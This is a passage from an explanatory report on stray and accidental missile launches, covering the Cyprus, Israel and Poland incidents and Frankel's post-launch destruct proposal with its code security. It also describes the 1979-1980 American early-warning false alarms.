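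BBC's *‘Stray Syrian anti-aircraft missile’ hits northern Cyprus* (2019) puts the crash site 225 kilometres from the Syrian coast. The War Zone's *Errant Syrian Missile Flies Over Mediterranean And Crashes Onto Island Of Cyprus* notes that Israel more often bombs the area around Damascus, roughly 320 kilometres away. Candurra gives the S-200 a maximum range of 300 kilometres. The 320-kilometre distance need not conflict with that range, because a missile's stated range is the distance at which it can hit an aircraft, and a missile that misses may coast farther.

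Identifying the missile took about ten hours and relied on wreckage. By late that morning Kudret Özersay, the foreign minister of the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus, had identified it as an S-200, according to Daily Sabah's *Missile that hit Northern Cyprus Russian-made S-200 fired from Syria* (2019). AFP's *Russian missile suspected of hitting northern Cyprus* (2019) reported that he said its markings matched those on an S-200 that had fallen in Turkey the year before. No sirens had sounded, according to T-VINE's *No change to UK travel advice following North Cyprus ‘stray missile’ strike*, so either nobody was tracking the missile or whoever was tracking it did not warn the people below.

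The territory's status made it awkward even to complain. Only Turkey recognises the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus, while the internationally recognised government of Cyprus claims the land but does not control it. The Turkish Cypriot authorities have no seat at the United Nations, so they contacted ambassadors and brought the incident to the UN's attention. Turkey's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *QA-45, 1 July 2019, Statement of the Spokesperson* (2019), supported them and wished the population well, but the response went no further.

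### Israel: the same missile and an air strike

The S-200 that reached southern Israel before dawn on 22 April 2021 had also missed Israeli aircraft. JNS's *What really happened in the skies near Israel's nuclear reactor* cites an analyst who traced it from a launch site south of Damascus, over Jordan and across the Dead Sea. It then flew straight towards Beersheba. It travelled about 300 kilometres in all, according to Al-Monitor's *Syrian missile exposes Israel's fragility* (2021).

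This time radar operators had a track showing that the missile would land in the northern Negev desert. This set off sirens there, and air-defence troops fired an interceptor, The Times of Israel's *IDF probing why air defenses didn’t intercept Syrian anti-aircraft missile* reported. The interceptor missed. The S-200, which carries a 200-kilogram warhead, blew up in the air, and fragments landed in a swimming pool in the village of Ashalim. The Israeli military said the remains fell about 30 kilometres from the Dimona nuclear reactor, according to The War Zone's *Syrian Surface-To-Air Missile Flew Way Off Course Triggering Alarms*. The reactor was undamaged, and apparently nobody was hurt.

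Israel knew almost at once where the missile had come from. Binnie reported in *Israeli air defences miss errant Syrian SAM* that Israel responded by bombing several Syrian air-defence batteries, including the one that had launched it. Israeli military assessments held that the missile was a stray and had not been aimed at the reactor.

The two S-200s had the same origin, cause and casualty toll. Where they landed partly explains why the one in Cyprus led to diplomacy and the one in Israel led to an air strike. A warhead falling within 30 kilometres of a reactor is more alarming than one falling on a Cypriot hillside. The missile also reached Israel soon after Iran had blamed Israel for an attack on its Natanz nuclear site and a column in a hardline Iranian newspaper had hinted that Dimona would be a fair target in return, according to Ynet's *Syrian 'misfire' could be harbinger of regional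 dangers*.

The biggest difference was probably that Israel was already bombing Syria. The battery had just fired at Israeli aircraft, so Israel had a reason to destroy the battery wherever the missile landed. That makes it hard to say how much of the strike was a response to the stray missile. Turkey could have retaliated in 2019, since it had troops in northern Cyprus and in Syria, where it backed Damascus's opponents. It chose not to, so hostility and military means were not enough to produce a strike. Software that had only the two flight paths could perhaps have ranked the Negev missile as more dangerous, but it could not have predicted either government's response.

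### Poland: working backwards from a crater

On 15 November 2022, during a mass Russian missile attack on Ukraine, an explosion at a grain-drying site killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village about six kilometres from the Ukrainian border. Ukrainian officials blamed Russia, and early press reports called the missile Russian-made. Poland is a NATO member, and The Kyiv Independent's *Media* describes fears at the time that the war could become a conflict between NATO and Russia.

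Russia's defence ministry said that it had struck nothing within 35 kilometres of the Polish border and that the wreckage came from a Ukrainian S-300 air-defence missile, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian MoD denies strikes upon Kyiv and near Polish border* (2022). Russia had a strong motive to deny responsibility, but it identified the wreckage correctly.

The fragments alone could not show whether Russia or Ukraine had fired the missile. They came from a 5V55, a missile fired by the S-300, which both armies used. European Security & Defence's *Assessing the causes of the Przewodow incident* (2022) notes that a Moscow bureau designed the 5V55 and a plant near St Petersburg made most of them, but that a plant outside Kyiv made them too. Using a database that matched missile types to countries could easily have led to the wrong country being identified.

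Investigators had to reconstruct the missile's flight. A Polish-American team examined the remains and the depth of the crater, then calculated the direction of arrival and the amount of fuel used, a Polish presidential official said in The Kyiv Independent's *Polish official*. Investigators can draw a line on a map from the crater back along the missile's path, and the fuel used helps them estimate how far along that line the launcher stood.

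The missile's maximum range is separate evidence of where it was launched. Polish experts put the range at 75 to 90 kilometres, which placed the launcher within 90 kilometres of Przewodów. Espreso reported that this ruled out Russia and Belarus. The only places left were western Ukraine, where Russia had no ground forces, and Poland itself.

Radar can locate the launch site faster. The calculation that predicts where an unpowered missile will land can also be run backwards to find where it was launched. The result is less certain if the missile steered or the radar track was interrupted. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Polish investigators say Ukrainian air defence missile fell in Przewodów* (2023), the Polish experts also used classified data from national services, and prosecutors reportedly knew the exact launch site. This suggests they had some tracking data, although the public evidence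 is mostly the crater, the debris and the missile's range.

Kyiv began to revise its position within three days, influenced by Polish and American information, according to the Warsaw think tank OSW (2022). Official confirmation took more than ten months, until late September 2023, when Poland's justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, said that the missile was Soviet-made but belonged to the Ukrainian military (The Kyiv Independent, *Polish government confirms Ukrainian air defense missile fell on Polish soil*). He complained that Ukraine was not cooperating with the inquiry. Poland treated the deaths as an accident and did not retaliate.

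### Why the missile did not destroy itself

Ukrainian crews had launched two missiles at one Russian target, according to the leaked findings that Ukrainska Pravda described. One hit the target, and the other flew on. It should have self-destructed after reaching a certain height, and the investigators did not know why it didn't.

Air-defence missiles carry self-destruct mechanisms because a miss leaves a live warhead above the country that the crew is trying to protect. Depending on the design, a timer, a sensor or the loss of the guidance signal sets off the warhead. If the battery, trigger, fuze or detonator fails, the missile can come down whole. For Poland, one plausible guess is that the mechanism failed because of age, since a missile made in the Soviet Union would have been at least thirty years old. Another guess is that the trigger depended on height and the missile, chasing a low-flying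 target, never climbed high enough.

A self-destruct mechanism that works still leaves debris. Both S-200s exploded in the air, possibly because their mechanisms had worked, but one started a fire and the other scattered metal over a village. That is still much better than an intact warhead hitting the ground. The mechanism needs no human decision, unlike command destruct, in which an officer on the ground orders the missile to blow itself up. It is a fairly uncontroversial use of automation, though a missile that destroys itself needlessly may let an attacker through.

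### More strays in 2025 and 2026

In newer cases, governments have been slow, and sometimes reluctant, to attribute damage to their own side's missiles. After about 20 drones entered Poland in September 2025, Polish media reported that a missile from a Polish F-16, not a drone, had hit a house in the village of Wyryki. Prosecutors said they needed expert opinions before they could identify the object. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said Russia bore all responsibility whatever the object was, according to TRT World's *Polish missile or Russian drone*.

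An explosion in Bahrain injured 32 people on 9 March 2026, during the American war with Iran. Washington and Bahrain blamed an Iranian drone. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that an American-operated Patriot interceptor had caused most of the damage. The Jerusalem Post reported that Bahrain acknowledged a Patriot's involvement twelve days after the blast, and only after Reuters had asked about it. According to Airwars, Bahrain maintained that the Patriot had hit a drone.

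Five days before that explosion, NATO air defences in the eastern Mediterranean shot down a missile flying from Iran towards Turkey. At first it was unclear whether the missile was a stray or a deliberate shot, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Iran-Krieg* (2026). The crews did not need to know which it was, because interception was the right response either way, as with the BrahMos.

Retaliation requires a judgment about intent. In these cases, the flight path mostly established where a missile had come from, but how governments interpreted it depended more on politics. Two Polish incidents in 2026 offer the closest comparison. On 30 July a Russian Kh-101 cruise missile left a crater about ten metres wide in farmland just over 100 kilometres inside Poland. Tusk said there was "no reason to think the target was Poland", according to Cyprus Mail's *PM Tusk says Russian missile appears to have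 come down* (2026).

On 20 November another Kh-101 landed in a rural area at Nowy Lipowiec. Polish officials said it was one of three objects, probably two missiles and a drone, that had entered the country, and that nobody was hurt. Inquisitr's *Donald Tusk says Russian missile crash in Poland appears intentional* (2026) reported that Tusk now called it a likely provocation because the objects had come down near Nowa Dęba, where European forces were exercising for a possible postwar mission in Ukraine. NATO referred only to an airspace violation, according to The Express Tribune's *Russian missiles land in Poland amid NATO drills* (2026).

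Tusk's revised view may have been right, and the flight path played some part in it, since he was arguing from where the objects fell. But that location mattered only because of who was holding military exercises nearby, which no radar track would show.

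## Stopping one's own missile in flight

A crew that launches a missile by accident is usually the first to know it was a mistake. Post-launch control would let the missile's owner destroy, disarm or divert the missile before it lands. Engineers already fit test missiles with explosives that an officer can set off by radio. Nuclear states leave this equipment off armed missiles, mainly because they fear an enemy would learn to use it. *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990), by a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a system meant to overcome that fear.

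### Destruct equipment on test missiles

On a test range, an officer tracks the missile with instruments. If the missile veers off course, the officer sends a radio signal that sets off explosives on its airframe, so that the wreckage falls inside the range. According to Frankel, an officer destroyed the space shuttle's boosters this way after the Challenger disaster, and another came within seconds of destroying a Trident II on its third test. SpaceWar reported that the US Air Force has also aborted a Minuteman III test in mid-flight.

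Software is taking over the job of stopping a missile in flight. The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves* describes a system that compares a missile's position with a pre-programmed path and ends the flight if the missile crosses a boundary. The Air Force calculated that a human takes three and a half seconds longer. Brigadier General Wayne Monteith, who commanded the launch range at Cape Canaveral, said that software would not make the mistakes an individual might. The Navy's list of unsolved problems includes enemies jamming or faking GPS signals, and software with a false position could destroy a missile that is on course.

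Software of this kind would also miss many accidental launches, because it looks for departures from the planned path. The stray BrahMos of 2022 appears to have followed its loaded path, so the software would have found nothing wrong. In peacetime, it would be better for a missile to destroy itself at the national border unless a headquarters has entered a wartime code. That would probably have stopped the BrahMos without anyone having to decide during the flight. But the headquarters would release the codes in a crisis, removing the protection when a stray missile was most likely to start a war.

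### Why armed missiles do without it

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) wrote that nuclear missiles "cannot be called back or re-targeted after launch" and carry no self-destruct mechanism. The United States decided against such mechanisms early in the Cold War. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) cites the journalist Eric Schlosser, who found that Strategic Air Command refused to put destruct equipment on operational missiles in case the Soviets found a way to blow them all up in flight. General Thomas Power, who led the command, argued that people who knew about a recall mechanism could use it to turn the weapons into duds.

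The crews' last resort was therefore to keep the missile in the ground. On 10 January 1984, a guidance computer malfunctioned in a Minuteman III carrying three warheads, and operators received a message that the missile was starting its own launch sequence. Following procedure, security forces parked a truck on the silo lid. The officer in charge later denied that there had been a real risk, but War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* points out that the procedure existed because someone thought an accidental launch was possible.

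The United States and the Soviet Union had by then signed the Accidents Agreement, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971). Article 2 covers any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The country that owns the weapon must notify the other immediately and make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage". Article 6 makes the hotline the main channel for urgent messages. The agreement has no expiry date.

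Frankel found it remarkable that neither the American government nor most arms-control specialists had paid attention to the second duty. Without equipment on the missile, a country cannot even try to stop it once it has left the silo. Still, the United States may not have violated the agreement, because Article 1 requires each side to improve its safeguards only "as it deems necessary", which leaves the choice of equipment to that side. The agreement supports the case for post-launch control but does not require either side to build it.

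### From detection to destruct code

Frankel's system first detects the launch of one's own missile. Sensors near the silos, radar at the missile field or circuits in the launch control centre could do this, and the infrared satellites that watched for Soviet launches could already see American ones. Satellites or naval radars could detect submarine launches. Cruise missiles give off too little heat for satellites to see, so each nuclear-armed one would carry a small transmitter to signal its launch. The slow cruise missiles he had in mind flew for hours, so the transmitter could wait long enough before signalling to avoid giving away the launch position.

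Frankel gives the decision to destroy the missile to the people who may order a launch, because only they can say that a launch was unauthorized. Below that level, different people would control launching and destroying. If a president passed launch authority down the chain of command in a war, destruct authority would go with it. This arrangement also covers a launch ordered by mistake, which locks cannot prevent. A president who had ordered retaliation and then learned that the warning was false could still cancel it.

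The control centre next sends a destruct code, a random number that matches one stored in the missile. The Earth's curve blocks a direct radio signal to a distant missile, so a satellite relays the code. Two or three geosynchronous satellites, which orbit at the rate the Earth turns, would cover most flight paths.

Frankel calculated how strong the satellite's transmitter would have to be. He assumed 50 different 32-bit codes, each sent six times, for a total of 9,600 bits. He allowed ten minutes but left the channel silent for nine-tenths of that time, so the satellite would have 60 seconds to transmit and would need to send 160 bits a second. The rest of the calculation is standard radio engineering.

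| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the receiver | Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 kelvin × 160 per second | 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts |
| Signal needed, at 100 times the noise | 100 × 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts |
| Receiving area of the missile's antenna | wavelength² ÷ 4π = (0.1 m)² ÷ 12.57 | 0.0008 m² |
| Concentration of the beam by a 40 cm dish | (π × 0.4 ÷ 0.1)² | 158 times |
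| Area over which the signal spreads | 4π × (42,000 km)² | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ m² |
| Transmitter power | signal × spread ÷ (concentration × receiving area) | 11.7 watts |

The missile's antenna is deliberately poor because it has to receive from every direction without pointing at the satellite. Even so, the 12 watts needed is about the power of an LED light bulb. Frankel cautiously required a signal 100 times stronger than the noise, although engineers usually consider 10 times enough. The signal would arrive at roughly the strength of the GPS signals that phones now pick up.

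Satellites could therefore supply enough power, with room to improve the design by sending the messages faster. Ten minutes of sending suits a 30-minute flight but would take up most of a submarine-launched missile's flight. Since the power needed rises in proportion to the bit rate, sending the same messages in one minute would take about 117 watts, a modest amount for a satellite. In Frankel's view, the larger costs would be the satellites themselves and fitting a receiver and antenna to each re-entry vehicle, the shell that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere.

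Such a faint signal would be easy to jam, but this matters less in an accidental launch, because the owner and the target both want the signal to get through.

### Keeping the code from an enemy

General Power feared that an enemy who discovered the codes could wait for a real attack and destroy the missiles in flight. The crudest method would be to broadcast guesses. A 32-bit code has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. If a missile accepts only 100 attempts, the chance that one of them is right is about 2.3 in 100 million. An enemy broadcasting to 400 missiles with different codes would have about one chance in 100,000 of destroying even one. A modern engineer would probably want a longer code. A 128-bit code would make guessing hopeless, but it would quadruple the required transmitter power to about 47 watts.

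Interception is a more serious danger, because crews would have to replace the codes from time to time and send the new ones to the control centre. Frankel proposes a one-time pad, a random key held only at the missile field and the control centre. The missile field compares the new code with the key, digit by digit, writing 1 where the two digits match and 0 where they differ. If the code is 011010 and the key is 110110, the message is 010011. The control centre applies the same rule to the message and the key to recover 011010. An eavesdropper with only the message learns nothing about the code, because every possible code has a key that would produce the same message. The method is unbreakable as long as the key is random, secret and used only once.

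Encryption does not protect the codes from a spy who copies them inside the control centre. A spy at one missile field could copy only the codes for the missiles there, but a national command post might hold codes for the whole force. Frankel suggests dividing the codes among several hardened sites, or splitting each code so that no single site holds all of it. If any three of five sites could reassemble a code, for example, a single spy could not obtain it, and the remaining sites could still reassemble it after two had failed.

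These measures make espionage harder but don't rule it out. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, told Frankel that a president would want to hear that there was no risk. Frankel therefore added a second number, the disable code, which switches off the missile's destruct receiver. No signal can switch the receiver back on, so an enemy cannot undo the step. The receiver stays on in peacetime and in a crisis. Once a president has irrevocably decided on nuclear war, the control centre sends the disable code, which makes stolen destruct codes useless. It can do this before sending the launch order. An enemy that stole the disable code could only make the missiles impossible to destroy in flight, as they are today. A rogue commander could do more harm with it, so Frankel suggests keeping it high in the chain of command even if launch codes are given to lower-ranking commanders.

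The disable code answers Power's objection for a deliberate war. It helps much less when a president retaliates on an unconfirmed warning, because Frankel would then leave the receiver on so that the president could still stop the missiles. If the warning turned out to be real, the missiles would be flying with their destruct receivers active just when an enemy had most to gain from a stolen code. The control centre could send the disable code once it had confirmation, if its satellites and transmitters had survived that long. Any missile that can be recalled is vulnerable to a stolen recall code, so a government can only choose when to give up the ability to recall it.

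### Convincing the country in the missile's path

The cheapest way to stop a nuclear missile is to disarm the warhead by radio. But a disarmed missile looks the same from the ground as an armed one, so the target may retaliate before the missile lands. Frankel therefore thought that disarming could not be the only option.

Destroying the missile while its motors are burning would be easier to see, and test missiles already carry the equipment. But on an intercontinental missile that phase lasts about five minutes, which may be too short to detect a distant launch, establish that nobody authorised it and send the order to destroy it. Frankel preferred to destroy the warhead in the middle of its flight, far above the Earth. The owner would use a hotline to give the target the missile's position, time and path, so that the target could watch it break up on radar.

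A suspicious government might still not believe what it saw. Frankel conceded that an attacker could stage a conventional explosion that left the warhead intact and on course. His alternative was a very small nuclear explosion in space. Satellites could detect its X-rays, which conventional explosives could not fake. This would be convincing proof, but it would violate the 1963 treaty that bans nuclear explosions in space, and a country that already feared attack might mistake a nuclear flash overhead for an attempt to blind its radars. The target country would also need satellites that can detect the X-rays, which Pakistan, for instance, is not known to have.

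Destroying the missile by conventional means and calling the target state immediately is therefore more practical, even though it proves less about the owner's honesty. Complete proof is unnecessary, because the target can defend waiting a few more minutes much more easily if its radar shows the missile breaking up and no others follow. The Accidents Agreement already requires Washington and Moscow to make such a call. In 2022 India did not use its hotline to Pakistan for two days, so even if it had destroyed its missile in flight, Pakistan would have had to interpret the explosion without an explanation during that time.

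### Unreliable, careless or reckless

Frankel found that retired submarine commanders were extremely uncomfortable with destruct equipment, mainly because it would add complexity and might make the weapons less reliable. They disliked launch locks even more, because a lock can stop a commander from firing, while a destruct signal only destroys the missile after launch.

Random failures would do little damage to deterrence. If the new receiver wrongly destroyed one missile in a hundred, a force of 400 would lose four. War on the Rocks reported simulations in which about 100 of America's 400 silo-based missiles survived an all-out Russian attack, so four failures would hardly encourage an enemy to strike first. A shared flaw is much more dangerous, because one software error or compromised chip could disable every missile at once. Using different receiver designs on land-based and submarine-launched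 missiles would limit the damage but cost more.

Don't Bank on the Bomb, a campaign against investment in nuclear weapons, objects that crews may take less care if they believe they have an "undo" button. It was responding to a $15.5 million Air Force contract with Boeing in 2018 for a new "flight termination receiver", which it took to be a self-destruct system for missiles after launch. The receiver was more likely for test flights, where such equipment is standard, but the worry about complacency is still reasonable. In 2016 the Taiwanese crew practised firing in combat mode on a ship whose simulators were supposed to prevent a launch, and having simulators on some of the missiles may have made the exercise feel safe. But the same argument would count against locks and the rule that two people must act together. Crews could also train as though the destruct signal would fail, because it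 sometimes would.

Leaders might become reckless too, launching missiles as a threat and planning to destroy them if the other side gave way. Frankel thought that forty years of nuclear history made this unrealistic, but that history is poor evidence because no leader had a recallable missile to bluff with. They did have recallable bombers, and in October 1969 Richard Nixon sent nuclear-armed B-52s on patrols over the far north to make Moscow think he might escalate the war in Vietnam. A missile would be far worse for bluffing. Bombers can stay in the air for hours and visibly turn back, whereas the target of a missile has at most half an hour to react and may answer with missiles that it cannot recall. That danger would deter most leaders, though perhaps not all.

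### A proposal for the Sentinel missile

John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Peter Levin, who runs a technology company, revived the idea in 2024 in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. They want the Pentagon to build an abort link into Sentinel, the missile that will replace the Minuteman III. The link would run one way, from the president to the missile. Technicians would load the codes and abort procedures immediately before launch, so an enemy who had studied the design still would not know which key to use.

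Allen and Levin divide the flight into phases by how a signal can reach the missile. During the five-minute powered phase, controllers could reach it from the ground, the sea or space. It then coasts for 20 to 25 minutes, when ground stations and satellites could still reach it. On re-entry, hot ionised gas surrounds the warhead and blocks radio. Re-entry and descent together last about a minute, and only a few seconds of reception might remain at the end, probably by satellite alone. The president would therefore have until shortly before re-entry to stop the missile. The link could be slow, since GPS satellites send their data at about 50 bits a second, but one of Frankel's 32-bit codes would still take less than a second to send.

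Allen and Levin rely on 34 years of progress in radio security, and they are persuasive on that point. Engineers now routinely recover very faint signals, reject interference and encrypt short messages. But Allen and Levin acknowledge that the scheme also depends on microelectronics that nobody has tampered with. They point to the physical barriers at Sandia National Laboratories, which makes chips for nuclear weapons, and to newer ways of protecting the supply chain. Those measures reduce the risk of a shared flaw, but nobody outside the programme can tell by how much.

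They offer less on how to convince the target. Depending on when it is sent, their signal would blow up the rocket during its ascent, redirect it into outer space or disarm the warhead. Disarming has the weakness that Frankel identified in 1990. A redirected missile would probably come down somewhere else, because an intercontinental missile reaches about 7 kilometres a second, well short of the 11 it would need to escape the Earth. Destroying the rocket during its ascent gives the clearest evidence, but it requires a decision within about five minutes.

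### What governments have done with the idea

In 1990 Frankel could find no official American study of post-launch control. Two years later a government committee under former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick completed one. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), a study group considered destruct devices for land- and submarine-based ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, short-range attack missiles and bombs. The group identified five options, called passive, active enable, active destruct, bi-national and open source.

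The public summary does not explain these names. "Active destruct" sounds like Frankel's system, in which a missile stays dangerous unless a signal stops it. "Active enable" may have meant a warhead that stays safe unless a second signal arrives after launch. That would protect better against accidents, because a missile launched by accident would never receive the signal. But an enemy could disarm the whole force by jamming the signal, so a military that insists on weapons that always work would be unlikely to accept it.

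The committee's recommendations on destruct devices remain largely secret. It also examined coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea. NTI finds compelling evidence that the Pentagon added these locks to ballistic missile submarines by 1996 or 1997, although the submarine commanders Frankel consulted had preferred destruct equipment.

People kept proposing self-destruct devices for missiles. Cole (2001) reported that former senator Sam Nunn wanted the United States, Russia and other countries to put them on their nuclear missiles, as a cheaper and more effective protection against accidents than missile defence. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that Congress ordered another independent review in 2022, which ended in 2024, and that officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan have attended workshops on holding their own reviews.

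No nuclear state is publicly known to have adopted Frankel's system by 2026. The evidence is best for the United States, where Allen and Levin wrote in 2024 that the government still had no way to divert or destroy a nuclear missile after launch. Other nuclear states disclose much less about their missiles, and a government might keep such a device secret for fear of sabotage.

### Conventional missiles and flights of a few minutes

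Conventional cruise missiles are easier to stop than ballistic ones because they steer throughout their flight. Frankel proposed that a signal to a nuclear-armed cruise missile should disarm it, turn it towards an ocean or the North Pole, make it climb high enough for radar to detect and switch on a beacon. He expected this to reduce the missile's range only slightly and to require far less redesign than a ballistic missile's re-entry vehicle would.

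Some conventional missiles already have part of this ability. Later versions of the American Tomahawk have a two-way satellite link that transmits the missile's position and lets operators redirect it to another target. The Anglo-French Storm Shadow compares the view from an infrared camera with a stored image of its target. If it finds no match and a miss could harm civilians, it can fly on to a crash point that planners chose in advance. Sabotage is less of a worry with these weapons, since an enemy who stole a code would disable a few missiles rather than a nuclear deterrent.

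The maker of the BrahMos advertises it as "fire and forget", which suggests that the Indian crew had no way to recall the missile in 2022. A radio link for ordering the missile to destroy itself could have worked, even though it crashed less than seven minutes after Pakistan detected it. Over flat ground, a missile at 12,000 metres stays within radio line of sight of a 10-metre mast for roughly 460 kilometres. If the launch was at Ambala, the crash site was about 430 kilometres away, so the launcher could have kept in contact for most of the flight without a satellite. The wreckage would have fallen on India if the crew had acted before the missile reached the border. The crew might also have been able to divert the missile to the Mahajan firing range, towards which it at first seemed to be heading.

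Arranging authority to destroy the missile would have been harder than arranging radio contact. If the crew had needed permission from New Delhi, the missile would probably have landed first. A rule for conventional missiles could let the launch crew destroy its own missile at once, because the worst result of a needless abort is one lost missile. Frankel's rule that only people with launch authority may order destruction makes sense for nuclear weapons, but it would be too slow here.

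Automatic target recognition would have helped India less. A missile searches for its target near the end of its flight, and planners would normally place the crash point near the target. A BrahMos on a wartime path into Pakistan would therefore have crossed the border before failing to find a match. It might have missed the house in Mian Channu, but Pakistan's air force would still have detected an Indian missile entering its airspace.

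In the Taiwanese accident of 2016, the missile flew to where the petty officer had entered a simulated target and hit a fishing boat there, killing one person. Software able to tell a small fishing boat from a warship might have saved that life by sending the missile into empty water. The ship's crew would have had less than the full two-minute flight to send a manual destruct signal. If the missile was flying 20 metres above the sea, the horizon would have blocked a signal from a 20-metre mast after about 37 kilometres, half the distance the missile flew and about a minute after launch.

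## False alarms in American, Soviet and Russian early warning, 1979 to 1995

Between 1979 and 1995, American, Soviet and Russian warning systems raised four well-known false alarms of missile attack. In November 1979, test data appeared on American displays as a real attack. In June 1980, a faulty chip put false numbers of missiles into American warning messages. In September 1983, sunlight set off a false alarm in a Soviet satellite system. In January 1995, a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket whose launch notice had probably not reached the radar's crew. Nobody fired in response. Officials and historians disagree about whether a few people's good judgment prevented a war, or whether procedures required so much further confirmation that no launch was ever close.

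### Routine alerts

American duty officers dealt with ambiguous warnings every day. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the alarms of June 1980, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes how four command posts conferred about such warnings by telephone. The posts were NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre and its backup in Maryland.

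In a missile display conference, duty officers evaluated a detection. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

| Conferences | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
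| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Routine conferences averaged about four a day in 1979 and twelve a day in early 1980. Not all were false alarms, since officers also conferred when crews moved or reconfigured a sensor. The counts exclude false data that arose inside the computers and communications equipment. NORAD guessed that this happened two or three times a year, but it kept no records before June 1980.

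Internal faults caused two of the four threat assessment conferences, those of November 1979 and June 1980. The other two began with real objects. In October 1979 an old rocket body falling out of orbit registered as a submarine-launched missile on a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon. In March 1980 a Soviet submarine crew fired four missiles in training, and the early track of one seemed to point at the United States.

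### November 1979: a test attack on the live display

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass Soviet missile attack, and its computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the warning was convincing because it showed the pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, and because more than one headquarters could see it, so it did not look like a local glitch.

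The defence secretary, Harold Brown, described the alarm to President Jimmy Carter in a secret memo included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly, as well as NORAD's processed version, and within sixty seconds their officers noticed that the two did not match. The infrared satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars, also working, had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, and according to Brown the officers conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

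The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, later gave a more alarming account. It reported that NORAD had concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching. This is hard to reconcile with Brown's memo, unless one headquarters still believed the attack was real after others had dismissed it. Brown was also defending a system he was responsible for.

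NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown had a motive to reassure Carter, but many officers could have contradicted him on such a simple point. Bomber crews did board their aircraft in June 1980, so later writers may have confused the two alarms.

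The same confusion may affect the best-known story about the November alarm. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that a military aide, William Odom, woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning. Odom first reported 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits the November alarm. But the alarm of 3 June 1980 began at about 2:26 a.m. and its displays were full of twos. Odom is also known to have listened to that night's conference call, so he may have called Brzezinski then rather than in November.

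Engineers were testing NORAD's new computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live display. Reporters heard incorrectly that somebody at NORAD had loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be reproduced. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds.

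After the alarm, the Pentagon banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. The Air Force then built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington took almost three weeks to reply and called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply insulting and worried that officials had become complacent about false alerts.

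### June 1980: a chip that printed twos

On 28 May 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds, and the backup centre's display briefly showed 9,000, but nobody called a conference. A much longer alarm followed on 3 June. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the timeline of the June alarm from declassified documents that differ on some details.

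| Washington time | Event on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | Strategic Air Command's display shows two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 2:27 | Its duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | The display has cleared, and the crews apparently receive the order to stop their engines but stay aboard |
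| 2:31 | The same display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference; its display soon shows 220 intercontinental missiles that have already landed |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon calls a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
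| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert, a minute after the conference closes |

The false numbers came only over the circuits from NORAD. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had recognised the error within minutes, because direct data from the satellites and radars showed no attack, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and each post saw different numbers. The false data also showed that 220 missiles had already landed, and the absence of nuclear explosions should have been enough to rule out an attack on that scale.

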